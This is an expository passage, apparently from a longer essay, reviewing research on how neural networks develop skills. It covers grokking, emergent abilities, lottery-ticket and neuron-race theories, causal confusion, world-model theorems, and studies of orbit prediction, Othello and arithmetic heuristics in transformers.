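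This is a clear case of gradual growth behind a sudden change, but it doesn't fit the simplest version of the incremental argument, in which each small step is useful because it makes the network more accurate. The network already got its training examples right while the circuit was growing, so there was hardly any error left to reduce. The change was driven by weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks the weights. The rotation circuit could do the same job as memorisation with smaller weights, so each small step towards it was useful. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

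The delay isn't inevitable either. With enough training data, the loss on old and new examples fell together. In a similar task, Liu and colleagues almost eliminated the delay with a training method that moves every weight by the same amount.

Nanda and colleagues could identify the hidden progress only because they already understood the finished circuit, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Anyone hoping to use such measurements as an early warning of a dangerous ability would need to know what to look for before the ability existed.

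### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about sudden abilities concerns differences between small and large language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. Nanda and colleagues point out that the same work also showed the loss falling smoothly as the models grew, even where the scores jumped.

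Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a test gives credit only if all five digits of an answer are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time passes about 3% of the time. At 80% it passes 33% of the time, and at 95% it passes 77%. Someone who saw only the pass rate might think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the model had been improving at single digits throughout.

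Where this explanation applies, the jump is no evidence for the threshold view, because every improvement in a digit lowers the loss.

But scoring can't explain all the sudden changes, because some happen in the network itself. When Chen and colleagues checked their results with continuous measures, which give partial credit, the breaks in BERT's training were still there. The induction-head transition is visible in the loss, which is also continuous. These changes occur while a single model is training, whereas the original dispute was about finished models of different sizes, so they don't refute Schaeffer and colleagues' account of particular tests.

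Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making sudden changes look gradual. In the 500 parity puzzles, the overall loss fell smoothly even though it combined hundreds of separate drops. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites similar results from language models, where Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found breakthroughs on particular groups of examples that did not show up in the average loss.

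Michaud and colleagues looked for such jumps in the Pythia language models, which ranged from about 19 million to 6.4 billion weights (not counting those that turn words into numbers). They tracked the loss on individual tokens across model sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many separate skills, each learned at a different model size. They may be right, but a single skill that improves gradually would produce the same curve, so we can't tell from these results whether the underlying skills are all-or-nothing.

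Researchers have more recently turned from whether the jumps are real to what causes them. One cause is the competition that Huang and colleagues found, which is not an effect of scoring because their small models did fail to learn the rare tasks. Another is that an ability may depend on several skills at once. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* cites work by Okawa and colleagues on image generators, in which the component skills improved smoothly but the combined ability appeared abruptly because it required all of them.

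Chen and colleagues describe a chess test in which language models had to find a move that gives checkmate. Only large models could do it reliably, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But when researchers checked whether the models' moves were legal, they found steady improvement among models that still couldn't find the checkmate. Nobody intervened to prove that finding checkmate depended on knowing the legal moves, though it is hard to see how a model could do it reliably otherwise. A developer who tested only for checkmate would have had no warning, but also testing for legal moves would have shown part of the ability developing.

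## Whether training selects a subnetwork or builds one

A circuit that develops gradually may still have begun as a lucky part of the random starting network, so we can't tell from the order in which skills appear whether training selected the circuit or built it. If training mostly selects, the starting weights should already determine which part of the network will succeed, and that part should succeed whatever the rest of the network does. Success should depend on what happens during training if training mostly builds.

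### Resetting the weights of larger networks

In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) repeated Frankle and Carbin's pruning experiment on larger networks that classify ImageNet photographs. When they reset the remaining weights to their starting values, the subnetworks did no better than ones with randomly chosen connections.

They then tried rewinding the remaining weights to their values from early in training. ResNet-50 kept its accuracy with 70% of its weights pruned and the rest rewound to 4.4% of the way through training. Inception-v3 did the same with 70% pruned and rewinding to 3.5%, and SqueezeNet with 50% pruned and rewinding to 6.6%. When the researchers pruned ResNet-50 in several rounds and rewound it to a slightly later point, they could prune 80% of its weights without losing accuracy.

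The same experiments bear on Kokotajlo and Filan's disagreement about whether a ticket develops the same way inside the full network as it does alone. Frankle and colleagues trained subnetworks both ways and measured the angle between the two sets of final weights. An angle of 0° means the weights point in the same direction, and 90° means they are unrelated. For winning tickets in LeNet, the small digit-reading network, the angle was about 53°, compared with 84° for random subnetworks. For VGG-19, where resetting to the start did not produce winning tickets, the angle was about 88° for both kinds of subnetwork. So even a successful ticket develops quite differently on its own, as Filan expected.

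These results don't rule out good subnetworks in the larger networks at the start of training. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning method may have failed to find them.

### When the order of the examples stops mattering

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied training noise, such as the random order in which a network sees its examples, to explain why rewinding helps. They trained a network up to some point, made two copies, and finished training each copy with different noise. Then they mixed the two sets of final weights in various proportions and measured the error of each mixture.

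The earlier model with two weights, whose output *a* × *b* should equal 6, illustrates this test. Suppose one copy ends with weights of 2 and 3 and the other with 3 and 2. Their average is 2.5 and 2.5, which gives 6.25, so the averaged model works almost as well as either copy. But if the second copy ends with −2 and −3, which also gives exactly 6, the average is 0 and 0 and the output is 0, so there is a barrier between the two solutions.

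Two networks are linearly mode connected if the error stays low all the way along the straight line between their weights. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if the error along this line rose by less than 2 percentage points. LeNet was stable from the start. For the larger networks, copies that separated at the start ended up so far apart that some mixtures did no better than guessing. These networks became stable only later:

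| Network | Share of training before the full network is stable | Share before the pruned subnetwork is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 16% | 3.5% |

These heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable, and they began to match it at a rewinding point close to the one at which they became stable. When the researchers reset a ResNet-50 subnetwork to its original starting weights and trained it again, it classified 73.7% of images correctly, 2.4 points below the full network. The same connections trained from new random weights scored 73.4%, so the original weights gave almost no advantage.

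The starting weights of these larger networks therefore don't determine which solution training reaches, since the order of the examples can still change it. The tickets also need something that the pruning method can't find in the starting weights but can find after a little training. This suggests that training builds something before any subnetwork becomes a winning ticket. This early building could be modest, such as turning neurons in a useful direction, and later training could still mostly strengthen what is there.

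The learning rate matters too. With a lower rate, or one that rose gradually, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 subnetworks were stable from the start and came within about 0.2 points of the full network. Some networks may therefore contain a subnetwork with good initial weights but lose that advantage unless the early updates are small enough.

### Tickets as small changes to the whole network

Wentworth proposed a version of the lottery idea that doesn't involve pruning. In his version, the tickets are the functions that the whole network can reach through small changes to its starting weights.

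For each weight, we can work out how a slight increase would change the network's output on every possible input. This gives one pattern of changes per weight. The tangent space contains every function we can make by adding these patterns, in any amounts, to the network's starting output. If training stays within this space, it only sets the amounts, because the random start has already fixed the patterns.

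The approximation is poor for a tiny network. Take the two-weight model at *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and suppose its output needs to rise by 4. According to the slopes, raising *a* by 1.6 and *b* by 0.8 should do this, but the output rises by 5.28. Now suppose the output is the sum of 10,000 such products, divided by 100. According to the slopes, each *a* now needs to rise by only 0.016 and each *b* by 0.008, and these changes raise the output by 4.013. In a wide network, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output, so the approximation can be very good.

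This version is easy to test in principle. One participant in the discussion suggested finding the best function in a random network's tangent space and comparing it with the result of ordinary training. For squared error, finding that function only requires solving a large set of linear equations. Another participant replied that researchers had made this comparison for infinitely wide networks, and that the tangent-space version usually did somewhat worse, though most of the tasks tested were not very hard.

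The gap appears to grow as the task gets harder. A later comment in these discussions reported a gap of 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR-10's small photographs and 18% on part of ImageNet. Making the networks much wider reduced the gap but didn't close it. Even on the digits, the weights followed a substantially different path from the one the approximation predicts.

A more basic objection is that training may not change what the hidden units detect. In the example with 10,000 products, the output rises by 4 while each product changes by only 2%. *NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features* argues that hidden units also change very little in a very wide network that stays in its tangent space. The output changes, but each unit keeps responding to the same inputs as before, so a unit that detects cars would have to exist at the start.

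In the exchange that followed, Wentworth suggested that a combination of many units might change enough to act as a new feature, even if no single unit does. He wanted to see experiments on the internals of such networks before accepting that they can't learn features. His critic agreed that a few combinations would change noticeably but expected almost all to stay the same. The combinations would then be of little use for a new task unless the useful features were related to the answer in the same way as before.

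*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, for a broad class of ways to scale up a network, the infinitely wide version either learns features or behaves like a method with fixed features, but not both. It also compares the two on a task that represents words as lists of numbers. With fixed features, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while in networks that learned features, cities separated from states as the networks got wider.

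So a network that learns features has to leave the region where Wentworth's approximation holds. This matters for deep skills because, as in the staircase puzzles, methods with fixed features can't use what they learn at one step to learn the next.

### A race between neurons

Results so far suggest that the starting weights matter but don't contain the finished skill. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) examines how a lucky start might affect single neurons in networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes.

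A neuron's incoming weights define a direction, which is the pattern of inputs that activates it most strongly. Its size here means the length of its incoming weights multiplied by the length of its outgoing weights. Starting from small weights, the neurons go through three overlapping processes:

- **Mutual alignment:** Neurons turn towards a few shared directions. Early in training, a neuron's target direction depends on the difference between the two classes, counting only the examples that activate that neuron.
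- **Unlocking:** A neuron hardly grows while it points far from its target direction, but its growth speeds up as it gets closer.
- **Racing:** The neurons that get close first become large and reduce the error. This weakens the slopes for the other neurons in their group, which may never catch up.

Before the loss drops, a neuron's size grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the cosine of the angle between its direction and its target. If these angles stay fixed for a while, then in the time a perfectly aligned neuron grows 1,000-fold, one 20° away grows about 660-fold and one 60° away only about 32-fold. A moderate difference in direction becomes a large difference in size, so researchers can then prune the small neurons with little effect.

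*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes simpler networks in which alignment and growth are more clearly separated. The directions begin to settle while the weights and the loss remain near their starting values. In Pinson's networks, nearly aligned neurons start growing while others are still turning, which gives the neurons that align early their advantage.

Pinson tested the theory on 250 neurons that learned to separate photographs of aeroplanes and cats from those of cars and birds. With 200 photographs and very small starting weights, a neuron's starting angle predicted its final size well, and its angle after 500 updates predicted it better. By the end, many neurons were so well aligned that merging them left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

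The effect was weaker under more ordinary conditions. With starting weights of a conventional size, the initial plateau disappeared, and merging neurons harmed the network. With 2,000 photographs, the neurons' growth fitted the exponential rule less closely. In both cases, early alignment still helped predict final size.

A neuron's role is also not fully settled early in training. Some groups learn later than others, so pruning too soon can remove neurons that the network will need. On complicated data, the target directions can also change once the loss starts to fall, and a neuron that was badly placed for the first direction may be well placed for the next. If deep skills develop in stages, this may be the most important limit on how much lucky starting weights matter, because they can't favor a neuron for a direction that nobody could have identified yet.

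*Luck Matters* (2019) proposes a similar mechanism for networks that learn to imitate a target network. Units that start close to a unit in the target network move towards it faster, and the outgoing weights of irrelevant units shrink to zero. Such results are much harder to prove for deep networks. According to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), extending early neuron alignment beyond two layers is still largely an open problem.

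### The case against the lottery analogy

In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) tested whether a winning subnetwork succeeds regardless of the other subnetworks around it, as a winning lottery ticket does regardless of the other tickets you hold. They accept that pruning can find subnetworks that train well alone, but they doubt that these subnetworks explain why large networks are easier to train.

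Researchers trained small networks to imitate a network with four hidden neurons. Some starting weights led a four-neuron network to imitate it almost perfectly, so the researchers treated those weights as winning tickets. They then added a fifth neuron with random weights and trained all five. Only about 65% of these runs succeeded. The original four neurons started from the same weights as before, but the fifth changed their gradients. It also had to end up not interfering with the network's output.

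A similar effect occurred in Conv-6, one of the networks in the original pruning experiment. Restoring some of the pruned connections, with weights chosen to oppose the ticket's first update as strongly as possible, made the ticket perform worse. This shows that the rest of the network can disrupt a ticket, but not how often it does, because ordinary random weights wouldn't oppose a ticket so precisely.

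The lottery analogy also predicts that extra neurons help far more than they do. A network with eight neurons contains 70 different sets of four. If each set failed 90% of the time and the sets were independent, the chance of all 70 failing together would be less than 0.1%. Martinelli and colleagues made this calculation with measured failure rates and found that actual failures declined much more slowly with width than it predicted. The sets are not independent, because many share neurons and even sets with no neurons in common affect one another's slopes.

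An alternative explanation is that extra neurons give gradient descent more ways out of bad solutions. Suppose a small network is stuck at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss. We can replace one of its neurons with two copies and divide the outgoing weight between them. The output doesn't change, so the larger network has the same loss. But the two copies can now change independently, and in realistic cases some such change almost always lowers the loss. The local minimum has become a saddle point, and Martinelli and colleagues call the new directions that lower the loss escape dimensions.

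They show this with a network of three neurons that was trained to imitate one with four and got stuck. When they split one of its neurons at the start and repeated the training, the two copies moved together until the network came close to where it had been stuck before. The copies then separated, and the network learned to imitate its target.

Bad minima also become rarer relative to good ones as a network gets wider. The families of perfect solutions outnumber the families of saddle points left over from smaller networks once the network has about 1.5 times as many neurons as the task needs.

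This explanation fits the incremental view well, because the extra neurons supply new small steps instead of finished parts. But a saddle point can still delay training for a very long time, as in the product of five small weights. The theory also covers extra neurons within a layer, not extra layers, so it doesn't predict that Bai and colleagues' multiplication network should have escaped when they made it deeper. And the theory explains only how a network reaches a low training loss, which the network could do by memorising shallow rules.

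Martinelli and colleagues also point out that Pinson's theory assumes very small starting weights and a period in which the set of examples that activates each neuron stays fixed. The theory treats a single neuron as a ticket, whereas the original tickets were networks of connections. They regard the race as a promising way to understand training and don't claim that the lottery analogy always fails.

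### What luck decides and what the task decides

The race suggests a way to combine the two views. The task may determine which directions are worth learning, while luck determines which neurons learn them.

*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in a simple case. The network has one hidden layer and learns a target that rises steadily along one direction in the input. With two neurons, the only perfect solution has one neuron pointing along that direction and the other pointing the opposite way. With four or more, infinitely many other solutions are also perfect, and training would not change a network that started at one of them.

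From small starting weights, though, ordinary training turns every neuron towards one of the two directions that the target defines. The sign of a neuron's outgoing weight determines which one. Its relative contribution then depends on its starting size and direction. An estimate of this contribution is the square of a sum: the size of its outgoing weight plus the part of its incoming weights that already points in the direction it will turn towards.

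For example, suppose two neurons that take the same direction both have outgoing weights of size 1, in some very small unit. The useful part of the incoming weights is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other. Adding the outgoing weight to the useful part gives 1.8 and 1.2, and squaring these gives 3.24 and 1.44. If they are the only neurons with that sign, the first eventually contributes about 69% of their combined effect and the second 31%. Different starting weights would change these shares but not the two directions.

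Addition on a clock gives a richer example. Networks learn it by representing numbers as rotations. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 neurons on a clock with 23 hours, which allows 11 rotation frequencies. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of these frequencies. During training, one frequency becomes dominant in each neuron, usually the one that starts strongest and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

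The starting weights therefore influence which frequency each neuron ends up with, but the arithmetic determines the 11 possible frequencies. The finished procedure also depends on having many neurons. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, and the errors cancel only because the neurons cover all the frequencies and those that share a frequency start their rotations at different points.

Training may need some initial luck even if it builds most of a network's skill. In *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) studied functions of yes-or-no inputs. They proved that, for a standard kind of network, noisy gradient descent can't learn a target function in a reasonable time unless the random initial network has some noticeable correlation with it. This correlation can be much weaker than a working skill, because it only has to give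 training a usable slope. A suitable network design can provide the correlation without much luck, as when an image network looks for patterns in small patches of a photograph.

The views still conflict over skills that build on other skills. In a staircase puzzle, the second input becomes easy to detect only after the network has learned the first. Luck can affect which neuron learns each input, but the starting weights don't have to contain anything resembling the finished combination. If planning develops this way, the incremental view explains how it becomes possible, and luck explains some of the details. If planning has no useful intermediate stages, lucky starting weights would matter much more, and the counting arguments suggest that good enough ones would be extremely rare.

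### What researchers have tested on language models

The rewinding and connectivity results above come from image classifiers, and the proofs about neurons concern networks with one hidden layer. For language models, we have more evidence that tickets exist than that training works by selecting them. Pinson cites studies that found tickets in transformers, including large language models, and *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) mentions others that found them in BERT after pretraining. Training may have built much of such a BERT subnetwork, so finding one tells us little about the random initial weights.

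*A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) studies the neuron-level mechanism in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer for processing sequences. In tests on artificial data, some "lucky" neurons turned steadily towards the useful feature, while unlucky ones hardly changed. This resembles Pinson's race, but the task was much simpler than predicting text.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) measured how well the main patterns in one layer's weights lined up with those in the next in larger networks, including a transformer. Some theories of simple networks assume that these patterns are aligned from the start. In the larger networks they weren't, and the weak alignment that appeared soon after training began later faded. Alignment between layers is different from neurons turning towards a shared target, so this finding doesn't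 refute the race. But it shows that these networks are far from the conditions in which mathematicians can prove such results.

Induction heads would be a good test of the reconciliation because researchers already know which parts the circuit needs. They could train a small transformer and find the heads that formed the circuit. They could then restore the network's starting weights, give only those heads new random weights, and train it again. If other heads formed the circuit at about the same time, the original random weights had affected only where it formed. If the circuit appeared much later or not at all, those weights had contained something that training could not easily replace.

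## Whether the result is a causal model or a collection of shallow rules

Even if we knew exactly how a circuit formed, we would still have to find out what it does. A network could learn a causal model of the world or a large collection of shallow rules, and both could make the same predictions on the training data. Their predictions differ when something that was constant in the training data changes.

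### Shorts, ice cream and sun

Some AI safety researchers argue that even a very large model can get causes wrong if it is trained on a fixed record. Suppose people tend to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines, but the record includes only clothes and purchases. Among people in shorts, 90% buy ice cream on sunny days and 25% on other days.

In a town where 80% of people wearing shorts are out in the sun, 77% of people wearing shorts buy ice cream. In a town where only 20% of them are in the sun, 38% buy it. A model trained equally on both towns learns that about 58% of people wearing shorts buy ice cream, which is wrong for both towns. More data from the same towns makes that estimate more precise but no closer to either town's rate, unless the data also include the weather or the name of the town.

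Confusing correlation with causation matters more when the model has to act. If asked how to sell more ice cream, it might recommend giving away shorts. A causal model that ignored the correlation might predict purchases less accurately, but it would correctly predict that giving away shorts would waste money. Developers train language models on fixed text and then use them to take actions, and those actions can create situations the text never covered.

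One answer is that a network can infer what the record leaves out. If a text mentions sunscreen and a crowded beach, the sun was probably shining, and the network can use the 90% figure. But without weather reports or experiments, it cannot check whether it has inferred the right hidden cause.

A more ambitious answer is that training on more data forces a model to compress it, and true causes compress it best. Suppose ten things depend on the sun, including shorts, ice cream and sunscreen. A model that relates them directly to each other needs rules for up to 45 pairs, while one with an internal signal for sunshine needs only ten links. As the model must fit more facts with the same number of weights, the direct link from shorts to ice cream should waste capacity it needs for other facts.

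Compression could well lead a network to represent the sun, but it doesn't determine the direction of causation. A model in which wearing shorts makes the sun come out, and the sun increases ice cream sales, is just as compact and fits the data equally well. That model would still wrongly predict that giving away shorts increases ice cream sales. Gradient descent also doesn't always find the most compact solution.

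People write about causes, which rules out that model in practice. A reader can learn from a written statement that the sun makes people hot without running an experiment, which is how most people learn most of their science. Developers can also let a model act and train it on the results. That may remove the confusion, or the model may only learn whatever correlations hold in its new surroundings. If the confusion cleared up quickly, the model could become competent in many new situations at once, which is another way gradual training could produce a jump in ability.

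### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

A fixed dataset may still contain experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to do science by studying other people's experiments.

The experiment used small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E. Some variables affected others, and these links differed from world to world. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what else changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action. A network learned to imitate the expert from records of its behavior, without ever acting itself.

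In the training worlds, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in worlds where D was the main influence on E. The network ran the experiments, found the new link and used it, and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler ones, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations between the variables.

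In a harder version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five mattered. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations that had not appeared in training.

Explanations could also supply information that the record lacked. In one task, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the record couldn't show which property mattered. In later tests, where each property singled out a different object, networks that had also learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. After four worked examples in which the answer depended on two of the properties, it could find by experiment that the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out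 reasoning.

These results contradict the strongest form of the causal confusion argument, that passive training can never teach anything useful about causes. They are also relevant to Yudkowsky's doubt about systems that learn from text without practice at making things. But the expert's records contained deliberate interventions, and the network still had to run its own experiments before it could succeed. It had learned how to find causes, which is different from having a correct causal model of everything in its training data. Lampinen and colleagues also used tiny worlds, and they expected active training to give more robust results than passive training.

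### Recovering what depends on what

We can follow the mathematics of a related case from the first gradients to the finished circuit. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) generated sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, called its parent. For instance, position 4 might depend on position 2, and position 5 on position 3. This pattern of dependence is the same in every sequence, but the rule for generating a token from its parent changes from one sequence to the next. To predict the next token, a transformer has to learn the pattern during training and work out the rule from the current sequence.

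The trained network does this in two steps:

1. The first attention layer connects each token to its parent.
2. The second layer looks for earlier tokens whose parent matches the last token in the sequence, and averages them to predict what comes next.

If every token's parent is the token just before it, this circuit is an induction head.

Gradient descent finds the parents because the slopes for the first layer measure how much information each pair of tokens shares. Suppose each token is 0 or 1 and copies its parent 90% of the time. It matches its parent in 90% of sequences, its grandparent in 82% and its great-grandparent in about 76%. Information can only weaken as it passes along a chain, so the slope is largest for the parent, and training strengthens that connection most. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified two-layer transformer recovers the whole pattern in this way when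 each token has at most one parent. In experiments, networks with more attention heads also handled tokens with several parents.

This is a clear example of gradient descent building a reusable procedure, but "causal" has a narrow meaning here. A token shares as much information with its child as with its parent. The network can distinguish them only because it can't attend to later tokens, so the order of the sequence supplies the direction. The sequences also have no hidden causes. If a record listed barometer readings followed by the weather but left out air pressure, the same method would link the weather to the barometer.

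### What competence requires

We can ask what a system must have learned if it performs well enough, rather than what training produces. Researchers usually call this knowledge a world model, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they apply the term to many things, from learned simulators to video generators. Two theorems use more exact definitions.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that makes one decision in a world of causally linked variables. Someone then changes the world, for example by forcing a variable to take a certain value, and tells the agent what changed. They proved that if the agent still chooses well after every such change, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal links and probabilities for everything that affects its success.

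A sailor's choices can reveal whether the sailor has a causal model of the barometer. Suppose the sailor gains 1 point for sailing in calm weather, loses 1 for sailing into a storm, and gets 0 for staying in port. Sailing is the better choice whenever the chance of a storm is below 50%. We tell the sailor that somebody has turned the needle down by hand. A sailor who understands that the needle has no effect on the weather expects the usual 45% chance of a storm, and sails. A sailor who thinks the needle causes storms expects an 80% chance, and stays in port.

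To recover the exact figure, we can suppose that something forces a storm with probability *q*. The first sailor should switch to staying in port when *q* reaches about 9%, since 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.45 is roughly 0.5. We can work back from that switching point to 45%. The proof repeats this with many mixtures of changes.

The theorem holds for almost all decision problems of this type, and the exceptions require finely balanced probabilities. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best ones, the reconstruction becomes slightly less accurate and may miss weak causal links. But the theorem depends on demanding conditions, that the agent can cope with changes to every variable and that its decision does not affect the world. The second condition excludes most planning, though Richens and Everitt think it mainly simplifies the proof.

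The result also makes the causal confusion argument more precise. If the training data are compatible with two different causal models, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every change, however large the network is. The theorem shows that such decisions require a causal model, but it doesn't show that training can produce one.

### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied planning over many steps. Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of situations, all of which it can observe. The probabilities of each action's outcomes never change, and the agent can get from any situation to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

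A world model here means a table of probabilities for what happens after each action in each situation. If *P* is one of those probabilities, we can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent a choice of bets. In the text adventure, a door opened 80% of the time. Suppose the agent has to try such a door 100 times. Before it starts, it can pull a left lever to bet that the door will open at most *k* times, or a right lever to bet that it will open more than *k* times. A competent agent pulls the right lever when *k* is 50 and the left one when *k* is 95. It switches when *k* is around 80, which tells us that the door's probability of opening is roughly 80%.

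The table shows the largest possible error when *P* is 80%.

| Longest goal (subgoals) | Shortfall from the best success rate (δ) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 19 points |
| 101 | 10% | 6 points |
| 1,001 | 10% | 2 points |
| 1,001 | 90% | 6 points |

Whether an agent must have learned a model depends more on the length of the goals it can achieve than on its success rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still have learned a fairly accurate model if it does so on goals with a thousand steps. An agent that cares only about the next step may need no such model, because it has to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work.

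Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random world with 20 situations and five actions. The agents did well on average but failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to worlds that an agent can only partly observe.

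The theorem has two limits that matter for the dispute over deep patterns. First, it shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. A very large collection of heuristics could satisfy the theorem if together they produced good enough choices. Second, the model may not answer some causal questions. If two things always change at the same moment, an agent can predict the results of its actions without knowing which one causes the other. It needs that knowledge only when somebody changes how the world works, as in the theorem of Richens and Everitt. An agent therefore needs less causal understanding to pursue new goals in a familiar world than to cope with a changed one.

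### Predicting orbits without gravity

Researchers can find out what a network has learned by testing it on a subject where they already know the right causal model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets. After training on 10 million simulated solar systems, its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems outside its training data.

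Newton explained such orbits with a single law: the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had learned something equivalent, it should have been able to predict forces after a little extra training, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described those predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

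They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's path and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor. The test was small and newer models have replaced these three, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

A follow-up suggests that the orbit network may have failed because of how its coordinates were encoded, which would make its failure weaker evidence for shallow rules. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) noticed that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, neighbouring positions were therefore no more related to each other in the network than distant ones. The network never built an accurate map of space, so it could not work out distances or forces.

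Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use:

- With 100 past positions, the network's internal activity closely tracked the size and shape of the planet's ellipse, and tracked the force less well.
- With only two, it tracked the force almost perfectly, and the ellipse less well.

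Two past positions are too few to determine a planet's elliptical orbit, but they show where the planet is and how it is moving. The network can extend that movement and correct it for the sun's pull. With 100 positions, fitting a curve works better. The networks given a longer history made more accurate predictions, so training favored fitting the ellipse over calculating the force.

An ellipse is a good general rule for undisturbed planets, but it isn't a causal model of their motion. If a collision knocked a planet off course, a network that fitted a curve to all the planet's past positions would predict the new path wrongly, because it would include positions from before the collision. A network that used the force would need just two new positions. None of the simulated planets had a collision, so nothing in training favoured the deeper rule. The researchers got the network to use the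 force by limiting how many positions it was given, and they chose the limit because they already knew Newton's laws.

### How much of the board?

The evidence from board games is more mixed. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello. The network received only lists of moves, but the researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions that could not have come up in training. The network was therefore using its representation of the board to make predictions.

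Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello would use the board position when learning a new task. They gave each position an arbitrary label, trained the networks on 100 examples, and checked whether they predicted the same label for different move sequences that led to the same position. A transformer pretrained on millions of games did no better than one with random starting weights.

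The networks seemed to group positions by which moves were legal. When researchers trained them to draw the board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because a network can represent and use the parts of the board that affect the next move without keeping an accurate record of the rest. The networks learned a model suited to predicting moves, which is what the task rewarded.

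### When the small steps only add heuristics

Training might start with heuristics and later replace them with a general procedure, as it replaced memorised answers in the clock-addition network. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of a language model saved during training and found no such change in how it did arithmetic. The bag of heuristics was already the main mechanism early on, and it gradually developed into the set found in the finished model.

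The heuristics are few enough to study. In Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for most of its arithmetic. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable heuristic.

This is a problem for the incremental view, because many small and useful steps led to a better collection of shallow rules. One possible reason is that the clock network was trained on a single kind of problem thousands of times, with a constant penalty on large weights, while arithmetic is a tiny part of what a language model learns. The language models also had to answer in a single token, without writing out any steps.

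Networks that behave similarly can also have very different internal structures. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the variations they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train others to copy the finished images. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network for a skull could open and close the mouth, while changing a weight in the trained copy tended to distort unrelated parts of the picture. The researchers call the trained copy's structure fractured and entangled, and suspect that large models have it too.

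The comparison shows that gradient descent can reach the right output without finding the parts that would make that output easy to change. But each trained network only had to copy one image, so representing a mouth as a separate part would not have helped. It would be more useful in a network that had to draw thousands of faces with different expressions.

### The record of late 2026

Since Yudkowsky called GPT-3's patterns shallow in 2021, language models have produced results well beyond what the systems of that time could do, most strikingly in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

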